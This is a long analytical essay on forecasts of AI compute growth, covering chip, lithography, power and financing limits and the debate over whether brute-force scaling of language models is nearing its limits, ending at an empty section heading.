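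| What is growing | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
| Compute available to OpenAI, 2023–2025 | about 4× | 0.60 |
| Cost of training leading models | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3× | 0.48 |
| AI compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 |

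The threefold figure has some independent support. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, estimates that AI computing capacity in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on it grew by over 140% a year.

Growth in the world's stock of AI compute will probably slow a little even if nothing goes wrong. Sales of AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. A stock eventually grows at the same rate as the yearly additions to it, so its growth should fall from threefold a year towards 2.5-fold.

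The fivefold rate may already be out of date. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is still Grok 4's. At fivefold growth, somebody should have trained a model with about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026. Either a company has done this in secret or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend.

### Gains that can happen only once

Training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, because spending on training rises 3.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before. On these figures, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and better chips account for the rest.

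Part of the extra spending pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. This can't go on, because a developer planning a run of more than about nine months does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, yearly growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold.

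Longer training runs also explain most of the gap between growth in training compute and growth in the world's stock of chips. Threefold growth in the stock and runs that are 1.4 times longer together give 4.2-fold growth in training compute. The remaining factor of 1.2 has to come from using a larger share of the world's chips on a single run.

That share still has room to rise. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power). At 30% of their top speed, those chips would do 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 3% of that. OpenAI could therefore do a run ten times larger than Grok 4's without buying more chips, if it took chips away from experiments and paying users.

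The leading companies can also grow by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If the top two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

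### Two forecasts of the end

Carey's 2018 estimate that the trend had 3.5 to 10 years left came from a short calculation:

> years left = log<sub>10</sub>(most anyone would pay ÷ present cost) × years for the cost to rise tenfold

He put the present cost at $10 million, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero including its trial runs. With compute doubling every 3.5 months, the largest experiment grew tenfold in just under a year. Compute was getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He turned one rate upside down in this step. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which hardly matters.)

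For a private company, he set the ceiling at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development. That is 2,000 times the cost at the time, so the trend could continue for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the US government, he used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that went to the Manhattan Project, which gives 5 to 6 years. If special-purpose chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last about four more years, bringing the total to about ten.

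Carey meant these as upper limits, and the trend broke almost at once for reasons other than money. Training GPT-3 cost thousands of times less than his limit for private spending, and even Grok 4 cost only a fortieth of it. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a single training run will cost $20 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030.

CSET did a similar calculation in 2022, with more dramatic results. If the trend OpenAI reported continued, training one model would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By the end of 2025, one model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. Even if CSET had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, growth this fast would reach that limit only a year later.

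CSET's third reason was the difficulty of making many processors work together. A 530-billion-parameter model from 2021 used 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further with the kind of model behind GPT-3. That doubt now looks mistaken, since developers used about 100,000 newer chips for each of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, according to *Slowdown After 2028*.

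CSET was right that tenfold growth could not continue, but according to Epoch AI it had already ended around 2018. Epoch AI puts growth since then at about 4.2-fold a year, excluding two unusually large Go programs. From early 2022, when CSET was expecting a slowdown, to May 2024, the compute of notable models grew about 4.4-fold a year, though the confidence interval is very wide. CSET's sense of what companies would soon do was better than its headline claim. It guessed GPT-4's training compute quite well, at 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP against Epoch AI's later estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

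Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the break is that, until about 2018, researchers were using far less compute than they could easily get, and they caught up by moving to existing clusters. Beyond roughly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they needed purpose-built clusters. If this is right, growth slowed because a one-off gain ran out, long before compute reached any hard limit. So the one-off gains now running out may be a better guide to the next slowdown than the size of the US economy.

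A more modest forecast has been more accurate so far. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate implies about 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then.

### How much of the chip supply AI already uses

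AI chip production has been able to grow much faster than overall chip production because AI chips started as a small share of the total. 80,000 Hours says they now take up around half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, so after one more doubling, further growth would depend on new factories.

Other estimates of this share vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. But The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an analysts' estimate that AI will use just under 60% of production on one of TSMC's manufacturing processes in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

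The two estimates differ in scope. Epoch AI's 12% covers three generations of manufacturing process, from 5 to 3 nanometres, while the higher figures cover only the 3-nanometre process, which the newest AI chips are moving to. Developers could in principle return to the older processes and accept worse chips. On the 3-nanometre process, going from 86% to 100% would add very little capacity. Most of what remains to be displaced is phone chips, and the same analysts calculate that a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's next processors.

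In 2025 the tightest limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. AI used more than 90% of the supply of each. Packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC's rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. The memory shortage looks slower to ease. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that two of the main memory producers expect it to last until 2028 or even 2030.

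### Lithography machines

The main limit on compute growth is probably the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out how much AI compute that supply allows.

Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's newest chips takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine some 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. Each machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can complete almost 600,000 passes a year. Three and a half machines can supply a gigawatt of chips every year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, compared with about $50 billion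 for the one-gigawatt data centre.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML could make about 70 a year, and Patel expected it to reach just over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total in existence to about 700. If all of them made AI chips, the industry could add 200 gigawatts a year.

This is far above present levels. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 needed only about 22 gigawatts, of which the industry had added about 15 that year. But the yearly addition would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2029 if sales of compute keep rising 2.5-fold a year and chips need a quarter less power each year for the same work, as OpenAI's figures suggest. Patel likewise expects the machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

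Patel's forecast of ASML's output soon looked too low. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company said it would raise capacity by 30% in each of the next two years. Starting from 70 machines a year, that makes about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected even for 2030. The total in use changes much less, from 700 to about 790 machines at the end of 2030 if output stays at 118 a year after 2028.

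### Growth of about 50% a year

80,000 Hours bases its estimate for the years after 2029 on this limit. Once AI uses all the advanced chip production it can get, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as that production, and ASML might supply enough machines for only 20% more chips a year. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or 56% a year, which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50%.

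The 20% is close to what ASML's new plans imply. Adding 118 machines to the roughly 550 that chipmakers would have at the end of 2028 is a 21% increase. If ASML kept raising its output by 30% a year after 2028, the number of machines in use would grow by 28% a year. Faster machines would make production capacity grow somewhat more than the number of machines in both cases.

The 30% for better chips is lower than Epoch AI's 49% a year, but Epoch AI measures performance per dollar. When factories are the limit, a cheaper chip helps only if it also gets more computing out of each wafer. The table shows how much the two inputs matter.

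| More chips per year | Better chips per year | Growth in compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 56% | 5.2 years |
| 30% | 30% | 69% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 49% | 79% | 4.0 years |
| 30% | 49% | 94% | 3.5 years |

At the present threefold rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years. Even the most generous row is a large slowdown.

The slowdown would be gradual, though. If the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year when growth in production drops to 56%, the stock still grows by 94% in the next year, 75% in the second and 67% in the third, because each year's production is large relative to the existing stock. The largest training runs could keep growing fast for even longer if companies gave them a bigger share of their chips.

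In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look at skilled labour instead of machines. They think skilled labour will probably keep all the computing that AI chips can do by 2034 below 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. This limit is very loose, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP a year at full speed, and the stock could grow more than fourfold every year until 2034 without reaching it.

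### Electricity and building time

80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40%. The United States would have to build power stations faster than it has tried to in a long time, and local opposition or a shortage of electricians could delay construction.

But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that cloud companies had told him they began working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that chips were now the bottleneck. Wei sells chips, but the cloud companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on him.

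Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these growing delays, together with uncertainty about what the investment will earn, would slow growth:

| What a company has to do | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
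| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to building times. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They pay for one step and wait to see what the new systems earn before deciding on the next, so longer building times mean longer waits between steps. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the growing delays move this to about 2035.

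So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in OpenAI's budget. Brockman projected $50 billion for 2026, about three times what the company spent in 2025. Some projects have also gone much faster than the table implies, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days. Epoch AI itself says the effect could turn out smaller. Chip factories are harder to build quickly. Patel estimates that they take two to three years, compared with eight months for Amazon's fastest data centres.

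Existing and planned data centres suggest roughly how long training runs can keep growing at this rate. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Nine months of training there at 30% of top speed would use about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or twenty times as much as Grok 4. That would sustain the fivefold yearly growth until the middle of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for a run of about 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by that autumn. By then, the trend would require more than three times as much. To stay on trend, a developer would have to train one model across several sites or build a larger site than anyone has announced.

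### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies that pay for it. These companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys 49% more compute every year. Together, these rates imply that the amount of compute bought grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches the actual growth in sales.

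Faster growth gets expensive very quickly. If the leading companies already use most of the world's AI compute in 2027 and still want to quadruple their own compute every year, their spending has to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even after allowing for better chips. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

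80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion a year, a tenth of the investment, but revenue is growing faster. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2026 rate, revenue would catch up with investment in about two years if investment kept growing by 70% a year. At threefold growth, it would take four. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since much of the investment is for other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media.

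People who expect the physical limits to be overcome are counting on this revenue to pay for it. At recent growth rates it would pass $1 trillion in one to three years, and 80,000 Hours thinks that sums like that might be enough to overcome the bottlenecks at ASML or in the power grid. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, so it could invest far more if customers paid for it. ASML's announcement in July and the growth in packaging are small examples of suppliers responding to demand.

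Chip supply takes years to expand, even with more money. ASML had sold nearly all its extra EUV capacity through 2027 as soon as it announced the expansion. Patel describes a supply chain of over ten thousand companies, where the mirror makers may have fewer than a thousand people on the work, all highly specialised. Chipmakers have also been through several busts and hesitate to build for demand they don't fully believe in. A surge in revenue in 2028 would pay for factories that open in 2030 or 2031, so it might shorten a slowdown without preventing it.

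Others think money will run out before chips do. An article in The Information about a panel of cloud executives calls capital the main bottleneck. One gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion. The consulting firm McKinsey expects demand to reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and meeting it could cost nearly $7 trillion. Investors have to commit the money years before they see the revenue. If AI remains poor at long, loosely defined work, revenue could level off while payments on earlier commitments are still coming due.

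The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, and it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent chips from its competitor xAI. Chip rental prices, which normally fall, have risen by about 30% this year, which suggests that buyers have not run out of money.

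Financing could shrink fast, because the same investors would probably lose confidence in many companies together. A shortage of lithography machines slows growth gradually and fairly predictably, while a loss of confidence could cut new orders within a few months. Even then, compute would keep growing for a while. The industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total to 20 million. If annual sales had stayed at that level, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year and 40% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out.

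### When growth is likely to slow

Forecasters mostly give dates between 2027 and 2030, but they are not all forecasting the same thing:

| Who | What slows | When |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on building times | Training compute, after one or two more years at fivefold growth | late 2026 to 2027 |
| Epoch AI, on the length of runs | The contribution of longer training runs | about 2027 (2025–2029) |
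| 80,000 Hours | Compute for training and running AI | after 2028 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | The largest training systems | after 2028 |
| Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | Chip production, limited by EUV machines | 2028 or 2029 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that all the main trends can feasibly continue until 2030. It names a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for an earlier slowdown. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that AI would use 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* now assumes somewhat slower growth, mainly because of EUV machines, and so does the group's forthcoming work.

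The agreement on 2028 or soon after is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours takes its 20% figure from Patel and the AI Futures Project. Still, separate calculations based on ASML's output and on planned data centres give about the same years. The best guess seems to be that growth in the world's stock of AI compute will slow markedly around 2029. A financial crisis seems the most likely cause of an earlier slowdown. Growth in the largest training runs is harder to predict, because it may already have fallen below its old trend.

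## The argument that brute-force scaling is near its limits

People who say that brute force is nearly exhausted can mean three things. One is that developers can't get much more compute, because chips, electricity or money will run short. Another is that developers will get the compute but find that each further tenfold increase improves their models too little. The third is that transformative AI needs some ability that today's methods won't produce at any scale. A shortage of compute would slow growth however well scaling worked, so the sceptics' case against scaling itself depends on weak returns or missing abilities.

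Weak returns stretch the range of compute in which the threshold might lie, which lowers the yearly chance by the same proportion whether compute grows fast or slowly. A missing ability has a different effect, because somebody has to invent something first, and that could happen in a year when compute hardly grows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that known methods will never be enough, and that in this case the missing idea has a 6% chance of being found each year, however fast compute grows. That adds three percentage points to every year's chance. In the even-spread example, the first-year chance is then 6.3% with fast growth and 3.9% with slow growth, so fast growth makes the chance only 1.6 times as high as slow growth does, down from 3.7 times.

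### What each tenfold increase buys

In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a small power of training compute:

> loss = k × compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Here k is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3, the formula gives:

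| Compute | Loss | Cut from the latest tenfold increase | Extra compute it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 900,000 |

Halving a model's loss takes a million times as much compute, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, finds alarming. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually take such a steep rise as a sign that a method isn't working. Better algorithms divide the compute needed by about three each year, but he thinks they leave the curve just as steep. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from the same kind of curve, that scaling remains productive but each added unit of compute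 yields less.

This is a good argument that scaling is expensive, but it does little to weaken the threshold argument, which is already framed in orders of magnitude of compute. Under the formula, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same 11%. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the loss falls by about 7% a year, and if it grows 1.5-fold, by 2%. The threshold argument is seriously weakened only if the gain from each tenfold increase also shrinks.

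Ord thinks it does shrink, because Chinchilla, a later Google DeepMind study, found a curve that flattens. One likely reason is that text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss. But a small improvement may therefore matter more than it appears to. If the unpredictable part is 1.7, a model that goes from 2.0 to 1.9 has cut its total loss by only 5% but has cut the removable part by a third.

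It is also unclear how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that small gains can be disproportionately valuable, because the last few words a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. For example, if a single mistake ruins a 1,000-step task, a model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one that makes half as many mistakes succeeds 61% of the time. If mistakes fell only in proportion to the loss, ten times as much compute would let a model do tasks about 12% longer. Estimates from real models are closer to 2.8 times as long, so the loss seems to be a poor guide to the abilities models have gained from more compute.

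Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) disagree in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, arguing from benchmark data that differences in loss do reflect important abilities. In their model, returns to compute shrink so much that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage. But the model assumes that AI learns to predict text from a fixed distribution, and since 2024 developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, where they keep adding new tasks.

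### The limited supply of text

Larger pretraining runs also need more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. It expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens, each used once, would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, some fifty times larger than Grok 4's. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that size around the end of 2027.

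Developers can delay running out of text by repeating good text a few times, generating more with models, or using images and video. But they also use text faster than the rule implies, because they train small models for longer to get models that are cheap to run.

Gains from pretraining disappointed some observers even before training text ran out. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling had run out as he had predicted, and noted that there was still no GPT-5.

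OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which probably took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. By Forethought's figures, GPT-4 had taken about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so on a logarithmic scale the step to GPT-4.5 was only about half as big as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People who expected another full step were bound to be disappointed. Pretraining has kept improving since then. Anthropic's pretraining loss kept falling through 2026, although better methods seem to have contributed more than larger runs.

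### How well reinforcement learning scales

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, just as people were losing faith in pretraining. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since, which is the most obvious objection to the claim that scaling ended that year. Sceptics answer that reinforcement learning has even worse returns than pretraining.

The main evidence comes from Ord's November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* It starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's score on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute the finished model used to answer. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised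 it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with that rate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Moving from one GPT generation to the next has taken roughly 100 times more training compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more compute when answering to get the same benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, so the same benefit would take six orders of magnitude, or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

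The early gains from scaling reinforcement learning were cheap because developers had started with so little of it. In Ord's example, it added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so a tenfold increase raised the total by less than a tenth. xAI's chart suggests that reinforcement learning and pretraining cost about the same for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended. After that, developers would mostly have to run models for longer on each query, and would pay for this with every use.

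Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from very few data points at one company. Another study found that a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale. If the best models improved as much, a GPT-sized step would take about 1,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million times more. The cost of a given ability is also falling, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. These falling costs are a good answer to Ord's worry about the cost of using models, but they don't make reinforcement learning itself more effective.

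Progress in the following year was much faster than the phrase "near its limits" suggests. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This doesn't refute Ord, who had allowed for another jump or two, but if these were the last easy gains, they were very large. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute rather than better training methods, so the score doesn't settle whether he was right about the slope.

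### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks extra compute no longer reliably produces better models. She argues this in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, and gave much of the evidence earlier in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Meta's Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

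Training compute also depends on the amount of data, though, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training therefore took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama but took only about five times as much compute.

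Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains why developers build smaller models. Small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users trains them on more text than the usual rule recommends. Training compute can therefore keep rising while models stay the same size. Developers also use distillation, which means training a small model on text generated by a larger one. This still requires training the large model first, though the result may look like a success for small scale.

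Compute still can't explain why Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon, which used five times as much. The two models came out seven months apart, and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year would account for a factor of only 1.9. So Hooker has good evidence that better data and methods matter a lot, sometimes more than the average trend implies. But she compares models from different generations. Within one generation, where the methods are nearly the same, bigger models still do better, as Llama-3 70B does against Llama-3 8B. The evidence against scaling would be much stronger if the smaller of those two models did better.

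Hooker's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Scaling laws reliably predict only the loss, and Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as calling the results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent". A forecaster can't tell from a smooth loss curve which abilities the next tenfold increase in compute will bring. Hooker also suspects that companies favour scale partly because it is easy to plan, since proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new technique.

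If she is right about methods, the yearly chance of transformative AI depends less on compute growth. But better methods also raise that chance in every year, so her evidence is a poor reason to expect transformative AI to be far away.

### Abilities that scale might never reach

Marcus has argued for longer than most that scale will never be enough. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he dates his campaign to his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that by February 2025 investors had put in about half a trillion dollars, hoping that scale alone would lead to AGI. He thinks language models do well largely because the internet already contains answers to most common questions, and that reliable reasoning will need a different approach.

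The classic reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. In each field, more general methods that could use ever more compute eventually outperformed those programs. This record counts against claims that scale can't produce some ability.

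But the record concerns methods that use compute well, which people first had to invent. Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they imitate what people have written and don't learn from their own experience. His former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company that will try to build AI without human data, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore a good reason to bet on scale in the long run, but a weaker reason to think that today's models will lead to transformative AI.

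François Chollet, a former Google engineer, made the complaint about missing abilities precise enough to test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. With enough practice from its developers, a system can become very skilled without being intelligent in this sense. Each puzzle in his benchmark, ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Practice on other puzzles should help very little.

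Scores on ARC rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a version of o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more compute. Chollet wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. He was right that larger pretraining runs weren't closing the gap, but developers closed most of it within months once they had a new method, so an ability that one method can't reach may need only one new idea.

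### The age of research

Ilya Sutskever, the best-known recent sceptic, helped start the scaling era as a co-author of AlexNet and OpenAI's chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably turned more compute and data into better models. He thinks research matters most again now that compute is so large and text is finite. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

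His main reason is that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then make up more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, which would explain why models score highly but still go back and forth between the same two bugs.

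People took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over, but Sutskever corrected this within days. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary and is already chasing it* (2025), he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that scaling brings weak returns. He also won't say what he thinks is missing, which makes his claim hard to check.

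In a December 2025 essay that Vasco Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that most jobs depend on skills people pick up while doing them. His example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that the slides look different in every laboratory and that nobody would build a training programme for each small task in each one, whereas a person learns the task from a few corrections. AI companies also spend large sums on teaching models to use a browser or Excel, and Patel takes this as a sign that they don't expect models to learn such things on the job soon.

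He also thinks people justify optimism about reinforcement learning with the success of pretraining, which followed a clean public trend over many orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning has no such trend, and people who try to piece one together from the few published figures get pessimistic results. He cites Ord's estimate as an example. Even so, he expects AGI within a decade or two and guesses that human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

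The strongest reply to Patel is that models have become commercially useful faster than he expected, even without learning on the job as people do. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what it would be if models could match knowledge workers, whose wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expected the companies to be earning hundreds of billions by 2030. Revenue is now around $100 billion a year, which narrows the gap to two or three orders of magnitude, and at recent growth rates it would reach his 2030 figure in 2027.

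Other sceptics think the problem is what models learn. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn how the world works by observing it and acting in it. Transformer describes two experiments with contrasting results. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal picture of the board. Another model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. Predicting text can evidently teach a model about the world, but good predictions don't guarantee it has learned the right thing.

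Most researchers seem to agree with the sceptics. For a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question leaves out the most likely path, in which companies keep scaling while their researchers develop new methods. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Someone could agree with both Hassabis and the 76% and still expect AGI soon if they thought researchers would find any missing ideas quickly.

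### What the mathematics results answer

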